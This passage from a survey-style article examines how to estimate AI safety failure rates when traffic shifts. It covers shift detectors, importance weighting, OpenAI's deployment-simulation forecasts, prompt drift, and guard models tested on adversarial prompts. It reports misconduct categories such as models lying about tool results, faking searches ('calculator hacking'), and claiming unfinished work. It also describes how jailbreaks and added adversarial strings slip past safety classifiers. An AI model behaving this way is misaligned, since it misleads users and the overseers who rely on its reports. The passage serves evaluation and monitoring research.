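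Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *When to Trust a PFN*, using a detector they had built for prior-fitted networks. These networks read a table of labelled examples together with new rows and predict the new rows' labels in one pass. The detector briefly retrains the last part of the network to change its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small set of old labelled examples. This is easier when the new batch is unlike the old data, so the detector raises an alarm when the loss on the old examples is unusually low.

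They permuted the labels in each test batch without changing the inputs, so that every example of one class now counted as another. Separately, they changed the proportions of the classes without changing the examples within each class. They scored the detector by the probability that it gives a shifted batch a higher alarm value than an unshifted one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows results for five of their ten datasets.

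| Dataset | Score with no shift | Score after relabelling | Fall in accuracy after relabelling (points) | Score after changing class shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.51 | 65 | 0.98 |
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.56 | 98 | 0.92 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.60 | 83 | 0.57 |
| UCI Heart | 0.88 | 0.87 | 52 | 0.76 |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 0.79 | 87 | 1.00 |

Relabelling cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points across the ten datasets. The detector's score stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value on nine of them, but rose from 0.57 to 0.79 on the tenth, Covertype. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this rise to their sampling, which drew examples class by class and so slightly altered the inputs when the classes changed. The detector responded to this change in the inputs, not to the new labels. Its score on UCI Heart was high even without a shift, because of a quirk in how the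 data were split.

The detector usually caught changes in class shares, scoring 0.92 or more on seven datasets. It missed even a large change on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, because the classes there look so alike that the change hardly altered the inputs. A label shift can therefore go unnoticed too if harmful and harmless requests closely resemble each other.

The data were tables, some of them numerical summaries of images, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would do on chatbot traffic. The failure on relabelled data should carry over, because it follows from the statistical argument rather than the detector's design. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports the same result for automated risk decisions. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, none of its label-free measures changed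 at all, in any time window or in either of the domains it tested. A revised content policy is a much smaller change than a permutation of every label, and it is no easier to detect. In practice, what people ask may change when the policy does. A detector could then raise an alarm, as happened on Covertype, but nobody could tell from the alarm how many old labels were now wrong.

Detectors also raise alarms when accuracy has not fallen. Nguyen and colleagues show that, as long as the new data stay within the range of the old, accuracy falls only if the shift moves traffic towards cases the model gets wrong. Most detectors respond to a shift in any direction. On Adult Income, the natural shift in the data raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors they compared raised an alarm almost every time. Their own detector raised none there but gave false alarms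 almost every time on Bank Marketing. An alarm is therefore a reason to collect labels, and the absence of one is weak evidence that a failure rate still holds.

### What assumptions about the labelling can buy

One response is to use a rule cautious enough for every possible labelling. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, worked out how this caution affects classifiers that may return several labels when unsure. Such a monitor could answer "harmful", "harmless" or "either", and send the "either" cases to a human reviewer. They proved that two labellings can fit the same old labels and the same new inputs but require different thresholds. A rule that uses no new labels and is reliable under both must return "either" more often than one of them requires. In the locked-phone example, a developer who ruled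 out no labelling would have to review nearly all 240 requests with the wording, even if every one came from a phone's owner.

The alternative is to rule out some labellings by assumption. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) assume that some way of describing the inputs links the old data to the new, so that inputs with similar descriptions deserve the same label, but the learner doesn't know which one. Their example uses points on a plane, but the idea also applies to requests. If the harmful requests in an assessment are all blunt demands for malware and the harmless ones are all polite requests for recipes, then either topic or tone alone is enough to predict every label.

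If the assessment had also included polite requests for malware, labelled harmful, the old data alone would have ruled out tone as the feature that predicts harm. If the new traffic consists of requests in verse for malware and recipes, the unlabelled traffic rules out tone, because the assumption requires new requests to resemble old ones in the predictive feature, and no old request had a similar tone. But if the new traffic consists of polite requests for malware, it resembles harmful old requests in topic and harmless ones in tone. No amount of unlabelled traffic can then show which feature predicts harm, though a few labels would.

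Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept that no bound is possible without assumptions, but argue that a modest one is enough. In their view the true labelling is never the worst case, since a worst-case labelling would make a classifier wrong on every new input and nobody sees that happen. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The critic stands in for a labelling that would be bad news. It has to be simple, namely a linear function of the features or output scores that the original network computes. If the true labelling is no worse for the original classifier than the critic is, then

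new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) + a margin for sampling error

Suppose a monitor is wrong on 5% of old requests, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of old requests and 11% of new ones. The monitor's error on new requests is then at most 13%, plus the margin. If even the best critic disagrees with the monitor on few new requests, the error has probably not risen much.

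Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets. The true error stayed within the bound in every case with critics built on the network's features, and in 99% of cases with critics built on its output scores. They also compared the method with several estimators, including one by Garg and colleagues that counts how many new inputs fall below a confidence threshold chosen on old data. That estimator was off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the bound from output scores, but it understated the error in 70% of cases. Someone making a safety claim would usually prefer the bound, even though it is looser. For networks trained to make old and new data look alike, the bound held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because that training also hides the differences a critic needs.

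Their assumption that a single labelling is correct for both old and new data is harder to defend for safety standards than for photographs, because it rules out any revision of the standard. After a revision, the old labels no longer give the monitor's error even on the old requests, so the developer would have to relabel the assessment data before computing the bound.

Rosenfeld and Garg also require the rule that determines the correct labels to be simple. Anthropic's distinction between source code and compiled binaries is probably simple in their sense, since a network that reads code should represent the difference. But a rule that depends on whether the sender owns the phone is not, because the text doesn't show who owns it. They also assume that nobody chooses the new data to defeat the classifier, whereas people who look for ways around a model's refusals choose their requests for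 that purpose and keep the ones that work. A critic might still find those requests, but past success on photographs is little evidence that it would.

Even where the assumption holds, the bound is too loose for the claims developers make. An average gap of 15 points is acceptable for an image classifier that is wrong a third of the time, but not for a claimed failure rate of 2%. Much of the looseness comes from having too few labelled tests. With 1,000 of them and 99% confidence, the margin for sampling error alone is 9.6 percentage points, however much unlabelled traffic the developer collects. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 92,000 labelled tests.

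## Reweighting old test results to a new mix of requests

A developer who is willing to assume a pure covariate shift can do better than a loose bound by reweighting the old verdicts to match the new mix of requests. The standard method is importance weighting, which goes back to Shimodaira (2000). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes its uses, including training and testing models.

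### How the weights work

For each tested request x, the developer first estimates how common such a request is in the new mix compared with the old one:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The developer then multiplies each response's score (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe) by this weight and averages the results over all the tests. Tests of a kind of request that has become five times as common get a weight of five, and tests of a kind that has disappeared get a weight of zero.

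In the earlier two-language example, the weights work out as follows.

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 900 | 100 |
| Unsafe responses | 9 | 11 |
| Share of the old mix | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the new mix | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 |
| Unsafe responses after weighting | 5 | 55 |

The weighted total is 60 in 1,000, which is the correct new failure rate of 6%. The developer needed no new verdicts.

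The tests contain only harmful requests, so the weights should compare the new harmful requests with the old harmful ones, but unlabelled traffic doesn't show which requests are harmful. The example avoids this problem because one request in 1,000 is harmful in each language. If that rate differed between languages but stayed constant over time, weights taken from all traffic would be wrong by the same factor for every test. Dividing by the sum of the weights, instead of the number of tests, removes that factor. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the average to score language models for a chosen deployment mix.

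This only works if the tests had the same mix of languages as the harmful requests in the old traffic. Red-teamers who write their own requests rarely match that mix. When they don't, the developer has to find out how the new harmful requests divide between the languages, which requires some labels.

### How much the old tests are still worth

The reweighted estimate is less precise than the original. More than nine-tenths of the weighted failures come from the 100 tests in the second language, so a few verdicts there could change the result a lot. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

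effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all 1,000 weights are equal, the formula gives 1,000. If the traffic moved entirely to the second language, the English tests would get a weight of 0 and the formula would give 100, the number of tests with a nonzero weight. For the even split, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360.

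Even 360 is too high here. The derivation in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) assumes the spread of the results is unrelated to the weights. In the example they are related, because the verdicts in the second language have the large weights and also vary more, since the model fails more often in that language. A direct calculation gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, about the same as 230 fresh tests of the new mix would give. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that, in general, the same weighted sample can be suitable for estimating one quantity and disastrous for another.

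The new failure rate is therefore probably between 3% and 9%. Another 400 labelled tests in the second language would cut the standard error to 0.7 points, while another 400 in English would hardly change it.

The loss matters most for claims based on tests that found no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a developer needs 299 clean tests to keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. Even 1,000 clean tests can fall short of that standard when the mix of requests changes. Suppose the model never fails in English but fails on 2% of harmful requests in the second language, which gives a 1% harm rate in the new mix. Only the 100 old tests in the second language could have found a failure, so all 1,000 would come out clean 13% of the time.

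Automated grades can recover some of the lost precision. Zhang and colleagues assume that a random subset of the tests has accurate labels and that every test has an automated signal, such as a score from another language model acting as a judge. If the judge's scores are higher in the labelled subset than in the full set, the method adjusts the labelled average to allow for this. The method works even with an inaccurate judge, as long as the judge's scores vary with the true labels. Across eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the unweighted version was 2.7 to 11 times as efficient as using the labels alone. The weighted version has only a theoretical derivation so far.

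### The two conditions

Importance weighting relies on two conditions. First, a given request must be as likely to get an unsafe response as before. Second, every kind of request in the new traffic must have had some chance of appearing in the tests, a condition called support. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) state the second condition more strictly, requiring a fixed upper limit on the weights, and note that researchers cannot directly test the first with observable data.

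The second condition fails if some of the new requests are in a third language that nobody tested. Suppose 40% of the new harmful requests are in English, 40% in the second language and 20% in the third. The weights for the first two are 0.44 and 4. The weighted count of unsafe responses is 48 and the weights add up to 800, so the estimate is again 6%. The true rate could be anywhere from 4.8%, if the model never fails in the third language, to 24.8%, if it always does. If it fails on 30% of requests in that language, the true rate is 10.8%.

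The problem isn't visible in the estimate or in the effective sample size, which is still 360. The only sign is that the weights add up to 800 instead of 1,000, and dividing them by their sum removes that sign. A developer who records the language of new requests would still notice the third language. A new way of disguising a request is much harder to notice because nobody has a category for it yet.

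The effective sample size can fall sharply when a language has few tests, but it does not detect a language with none. If one of the safe second-language tests had been in the third language instead, it would get a weight of 200, and the effective sample size would fall to 24 even though the tests would cover one more language. The estimate would be 4.8% if the model passed that test and 24.8% if it failed. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes how a few data points, or even one, can dominate a weighted result in this way.

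When a developer can measure the untested share of harmful requests, it can report a range for the failure rate instead of a single number. The lower end is the rate if the model fails on none of the untested requests, and the upper end is the rate if it fails on all of them. The range is as wide as the untested share, so an untested share of 1% makes it one percentage point wide, which is half of a claimed failure rate of 2%.

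The skewed labelling described earlier can also cause support to fail. When only some of the old cases have labels, Ulichney and Coston give each labelled case a second weight, equal to one divided by the chance that a case like it got a label. If reviewers read every flagged conversation and a random 1% of the rest, each unflagged conversation they read would count 100 times. In tests on intensive-care records, the combined method gave more accurate estimates of the true error than methods that corrected for only the new mix or only the missing labels. It can't help a developer whose reviewers read only flagged conversations, because there are no labelled unflagged conversations to weight.

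### Why the weights are hard to estimate for text

Reweighting by language is easy because there are only a few languages and a developer can count the requests in each. Reweighting by the full text of a request is harder because most long requests occur only once, so almost no request would appear in both the tests and the new traffic.

The usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell old requests from new ones. If it assigns a request the probability c of being new, then

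w(x) = c / (1 − c) · (number of old requests / number of new requests)

With 1,000 old and 1,000 new requests in the two-language example, 100 of the old and 500 of the new requests are in the second language. The probability that a request in that language is new is therefore 500/600, and the formula gives the correct weight of 5.

For text, this classifier usually works on embeddings, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent what it has read. If each list has more numbers than there are requests, a simple linear classifier can usually separate any two groups of requests, even two random halves of the same data. It then gives every old request a near-zero probability of being new, so all the weights shrink towards zero.

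Theory is of limited help here. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that they are known exactly. Neither assumption is safe for chatbot traffic, where a new trick can make a rare kind of request common within days.

### A test on safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried both shift detection and reweighting on monitors for language models. The study covered four classifiers: DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, with 86 million parameters each, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, with 8 and 9 billion. There were five types of shift:

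- harmful prompts that another model had paraphrased
- prompts rewritten in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore
- harmful passages placed inside long, harmless conversations
- jailbreak prompts from public collections
- harmful prompts with a string of characters added to fool a classifier

Using 20 random seeds and two sizes of comparison window brought the total to 800 runs. Each run fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts and then 300 shifted ones. A detector compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with its scores at the start, and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much.

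In 86.8% of runs, the detector raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. In the other runs, it raised a false alarm, either before the shift or on the unshifted stream. With the smaller window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the shift. The current version of the paper makes nineteen corrections to an earlier one, but this result barely changed.

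Leong cautions that the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so the study measured a change in scores and not a loss of accuracy. The base rate of harmful prompts jumped from zero to nearly 100% when the wording changed. A perfect classifier would also have triggered the detector, because its scores should rise when harmful prompts arrive. Conversely, in a separate test with 22 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa, its scores stayed close to those for harmless prompts, and the detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

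The reference prompts were also more uniform than real traffic. When Leong tested DeBERTa on harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on a representative sample of that mixture lowered it to 2.6%. A developer would therefore need to set the threshold on its own traffic.

The reweighting experiment is more relevant to failure rates. Each classifier could return one label, both or neither. The share of returned sets that contain the correct label is called coverage, and the target was 90%. The cut-off for including a label came from 300 old examples. After an alarm, the system reweighted those examples to resemble the new prompts, using weights estimated from embeddings and kept between 0.1 and 10.

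For three of the four classifiers, every weight ended up at the minimum of 0.1. The classifier that estimated the weights had separated the old examples from the new prompts perfectly, so no old example resembled the new prompts. Because the weights were equal, the reweighting had almost no effect. Coverage had fallen by as much as 72.5 percentage points, and these three classifiers regained at most 10. DeBERTa, whose weights did not all fall to the minimum, regained 39 points on paraphrased prompts but only 2 on those with added strings.

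Equal weights also give the highest possible effective sample size, 300 out of 300, so a developer who relied on that measure would have thought the correction was working perfectly. If the weights became equal in the two-language example, the reweighted estimate would be the old failure rate of 2%, with no apparent loss of precision.

Leong then compressed each embedding to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The effective sample sizes fell to about 20 and 85, as expected when weights differ. The repair was fragile, because ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 numbers, and both models' weights did with 128. Leong measured the recovery in coverage only on this type of shift.

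The collapse has two possible causes, which call for different responses. Long embeddings may let the classifier separate groups that are actually alike, in which case compressing the embeddings is a sensible fix. Leong found evidence of this for Text-Moderation by randomly splitting harmless prompts into "old" and "new". The classifier still told the two groups apart 94% of the time on the prompts used to train it, but did no better than chance on others, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. Old and new prompts may also differ so much that the old tests don't cover the new kinds of prompts. This may well be true of harmless examples and jailbreaks, and if so, evaluators should report no estimate.

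The recovered coverage is weak evidence that the new weights were right. All the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the mix of requests was not the only thing that changed. A classifier can also raise its coverage by returning both labels more often, and Leong did not measure how often it returned both.

### What fewer features can lose

Compression makes the weights easier to estimate. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends selecting fewer features before weighting, because this can raise the effective sample size. But by the theorem from Tasche described earlier, compression can also break the first condition if the shorter description leaves out something relevant to the label.

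The error can be large. In Tasche's bell-curve example, the positive class makes up about 76% of the new data, but a flag set at the midpoint between the curves gives an estimate of about 56%. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a flag has only two values while the probability of the positive class varies continuously with the input.

For a failure rate, the label is the verdict, so the summary has to keep whatever affects how likely the model is to respond unsafely. Suppose the developer in the two-language example records only a monitor's score, which reflects how explicit a request is but not its language. As the second language grows from 10% to 50% of traffic, the distribution of scores stays the same, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 2% while the true rate rises to 6%.

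A monitor's score can be enough to estimate the base rate of harmful requests. Tasche's theorem allows any summary from which one could recover the exact probability that a request is harmful, so a perfect score would be enough. But two equally harmful requests can have very different chances of getting past the model's refusals, and a score for harm alone does not distinguish them.

Compressed embeddings carry a similar risk. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that affect the verdict. Leong's 32 numbers retained 82% to 91% of the variation in the embeddings, but the experiment did not show whether the discarded part mattered for safety. Using the full text of a request would avoid this problem, but nobody can estimate weights for it. The developer therefore has to choose a description short enough to give usable weights and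 detailed enough to keep the verdicts stable.

The developer can partly check that choice, because Tasche's condition concerns only the old data. If the model failed more often in long conversations than in short ones in the same language, then language alone is not enough. With only 20 failures in 1,000 tests, though, the check would reveal only large differences. A short list of features known to affect failure rates, such as the language and whether there is a system prompt, is probably a better starting point than an embedding nobody can interpret.

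### Estimating errors from confidence

Another family of methods uses the classifier's own confidence instead of weights. The best known is average thresholded confidence, the estimator from Garg and colleagues that Rosenfeld and Garg compared with their bound. Suppose a monitor is wrong on 50 of 1,000 old requests. The developer sets a confidence threshold that exactly 50 of those requests fall below, then counts how many new requests fall below it. If 120 in 1,000 do, the estimated error rate is 12%. The estimate is correct only if there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as correct answers below it, which the method guarantees only on the old data. If 30 of the 120 low-confidence answers were correct and another 80 answers were wrong despite high confidence, the true error rate would be 17%. On image collections, the better version of the method was off by 7 to 18 percentage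 points on average when the new data contained unfamiliar types of object within each class, compared with 4 to 10 for familiar types. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models to get a better score, but still applies one threshold to the new data.

These methods suit monitors better than chatbots, which have no built-in score for how likely a response is to be safe. The probabilities a model assigns to its own words are poor estimates even of whether an answer is correct. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that confidence based on these probabilities differed from actual accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points when the language of the problems changed between calibration and testing. A developer could use an automated grader's confidence instead,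 but would have to assume that the grader's mistakes also cancel out in the new traffic.

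## How much real changes in requests move measured failure rates

In the invented service, a new mix of languages tripled the failure rate. Few people can check whether changes in real traffic have effects that large, because they would need access to users' conversations and a way to grade the answers. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used conversations with older models to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release.

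### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, starts from conversations with a model already in use, such as GPT-5.2. The researchers pick user messages at random and cut each conversation off right after the chosen message. The candidate model, such as GPT-5.4, then writes a new answer. An automated grader checks each answer for a list of faults, and the share of answers with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.

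The forecast and the later measurement use the same candidate model and the same grader, so apart from chance they can differ only if the requests changed or the replay failed to reproduce the conditions of real use. Some change in requests is unavoidable, because in the replay the older model wrote the earlier answers in each conversation.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions. The researchers tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

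The rates measure the share of all answers that were faulty, so they resemble unsafe responses per million requests more than a failure rate per harmful request. They would rise if a larger share of requests were harmful or if requests were harder, and the study does not separate the two effects.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release, then revised them after release once they had made the replay more realistic. They finalized the revised forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

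### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. The most common fault in GPT-5.4 was more than 100 times as frequent as the rarest, so any forecast that roughly identifies the common faults will correlate well with the outcome. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2.

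The table shows six of the 20 categories, in faulty answers per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

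The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over the three releases, the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right (54%). Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where they had found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. Excluding those three cases narrows the gap to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Over all categories, including the ones the existing tests don't cover, the simulation got the direction of 84% of the large changes right.

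The results did not support the main registered hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast better than the assumption of no change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of cases they later observed. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Common faults affect this score most, and the simulation would have had the better average without one of them, fabricated facts, for which it forecast less than half the real rate. The researchers also disclose that the registered figures for this category contained a copying error, which favoured their method until they corrected it.

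Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation came closer to the GPT-5.4 rate than the old rate did in only three of those nine, but in 8 of the 11 that changed by at least that much. The results are still fairly reassuring for someone who relies on an old rate. The typical old rate was off by a factor of about 1.5 and the worst by a factor of between five and six, even though both the model and the traffic had changed.

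The simulation's worst error was far larger and involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Splitting the error between the replay and the requests

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after its release. These contain the right requests, so any difference from the real rate comes from the replay. The effect of the requests then shows up when one compares this replay with the replay on GPT-5.2's conversations, because the model and the replay conditions are the same in both. The two parts multiply:

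forecast / actual = (replay on old requests / replay on new requests) · (replay on new requests / actual)

Suppose a fault actually occurs in 40 of every 100,000 answers, but the replay finds it in 10 per 100,000 on the new requests and 20 per 100,000 on the old ones. The replay understates the rate by a factor of four, and using the old requests overstates it by a factor of two, so the forecast of 20 is half the actual rate. Because the two errors can cancel like this, an accurate forecast does not prove that both are small.

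For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from imperfect replay. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. If so, imperfect replay accounts for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking.

The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the answers with different software from that used to serve real users, which they have since corrected. Tools are harder to replay faithfully, because this requires web pages and files as they were at the time. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a language model imitated the tools, and a second model tried to tell the real ending of each session from the replayed one. At first, the second model mistook the replay for the real ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing,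 once the imitating model had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network access.

By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a median error from the replay of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content. OpenAI now also compares one simulation with another, so errors they share should largely cancel. But it had changed the method too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the outcomes. The estimate of 2.5 is therefore still based on one release and two weeks of traffic.

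A factor of 2.5 is small next to 21, but it would turn a claimed rate of 2% into 5%. Some of it may be chance, since a fault that occurs twice in 100,000 answers would appear only about four times in 200,000 conversations. It also comes from the worst of 20 categories, so the requests had a smaller effect on most rates.

### Changes over weeks and over years

The same data show how rates change while one model stays in service, which is closer to the situation of a developer with a published claim. For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between deployments. For the categories with the largest changes, switching models made more difference.

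Changes in what users ask are only one possible reason for the variation within a deployment. OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods. A new system prompt changes the request, but some of the other adjustments may have changed the system that answers it. Chance also affects the measured rates. The GPT-5.1 sample contains roughly 50,000 conversations a week, so a fault with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear two or three times in a typical week, and its weekly rate would vary even if nothing had changed. Williams and colleagues suggest that a forecast should probably use the most recent traffic available, whereas theirs used a longer period.

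Much older conversations gave worse forecasts, but the loss was modest. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat's users had also agreed to publish their chats in return for free access, so they may differ from ChatGPT's users in other ways. Even so, forecasts from the old chats correctly predicted which of two models would show a given fault less often 64% of the time.

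The average error understates how poorly old chats predict some faults. In a companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked at six faults connected with tools and long tasks, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Prediction errors on these six faults were about 37 times as large as on the others. A few extreme ratios probably inflate that number, because the average error over all eight misconduct categories, which include these six, was only 3.6-fold. But it makes sense that predictions from the old chats were worst for the kinds of request they hardly contained.

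### What the replayed traffic leaves out

These results all come from successive models in one series, released within about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. For example, a model that gains the ability to run a user's computer will get requests that nobody sent to its predecessor.

The main study also covers only ordinary chats from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding product and software that calls the models directly. People with something to hide may well prefer some of these, so harmful requests could change more there.

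OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. The researchers searched the GPT-5.4 traffic for new kinds of misconduct and found none. They calculated that the search would detect any new kind more frequent than about 3 in 100,000, assuming it never misses one that appears at least ten times.

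The graders stayed fixed throughout, which lets the comparison isolate the effect of the requests. It also means that a change in the grading standard could not affect any of these numbers.

Despite these limits, replayed traffic resembles real use much more closely than conventional tests do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real ones and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Because conventional tests are so easy to tell apart from real use, importance weights would probably collapse as they did in Leong's experiment, so a developer could not expect to estimate the failure rate in ordinary traffic from those tests.

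### How far prompts drift

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured the change in requests directly. They split about 479,000 opening prompts from WildChat, all classified as English, in three ways: by date into 12 equal periods, by type of user (how early people joined and how much they wrote) into eight groups, and by place into nine cities and regions. Pairing these slices gave 192 settings, each with an old population of prompts and a new one.

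Their most sensitive measure of shift, MAUVE, sorts prompts into clusters according to a language model's internal representation of them, then compares how common each cluster is in two samples. Scores range from near 0 for samples that hardly overlap to near 1 for samples that overlap almost completely. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, barely distinguished real shifts from random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models had been trained on so much text that few prompts were hard for them to predict. A developer who watched only perplexity could have missed shifts that were obvious on MAUVE.

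To measure the effect on performance, they trained one small open model on prompts and answers from the old population and another on data that matched the new population. Both models answered 100 prompts from the new population, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| What changed | Settings | MAUVE | Old-data model lost | Won | Tied |
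|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's abstract summarises these results as a 73% average loss, meaning that the model trained on old data lost 73% of comparisons on average. This figure doesn't measure how much worse its answers were, since a judge who slightly preferred the rival's answer every time would produce a loss rate of 100%. The comparison is also between two differently trained models, so it doesn't show how one fixed model's performance changes between old and new requests, which is what a safety claim depends on.

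The size of a shift also doesn't reliably predict the loss rate. Measured by MAUVE, prompts differed less between user types than between time periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high for user types. This is probably partly because the rival model's training data in the time settings could come from any period up to the test date. That included the early periods used to train the old-data model, so the two models had learned from similar prompts.

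The study measured no safety outcomes. The judge's instructions covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and Seegmiller and Preum used a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations. The study is good evidence that the mix of ordinary prompts changes a great deal between places and within a year. It does not show whether these changes make unsafe responses more common, or how harmful requests themselves change.

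### Guard models on unfamiliar harmful prompts

Measured failure rates change much more when someone chooses the new requests to be difficult. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guard models, monitors that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The test set had 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study and intended to be hard.

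Every model was less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Among the nine models with published figures for both sets, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop, 57.2 percentage points, although it was the most accurate on the public prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest, 6.5 points.

These gaps mix two kinds of shift. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless (38%), but only 10 of the 145 new ones were (7%). Accuracy counts correct decisions on both harmful and harmless prompts, so it can change when their proportions change. Young's overall results for each type are enough to work out how many harmful prompts each model classified correctly in each set. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

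| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
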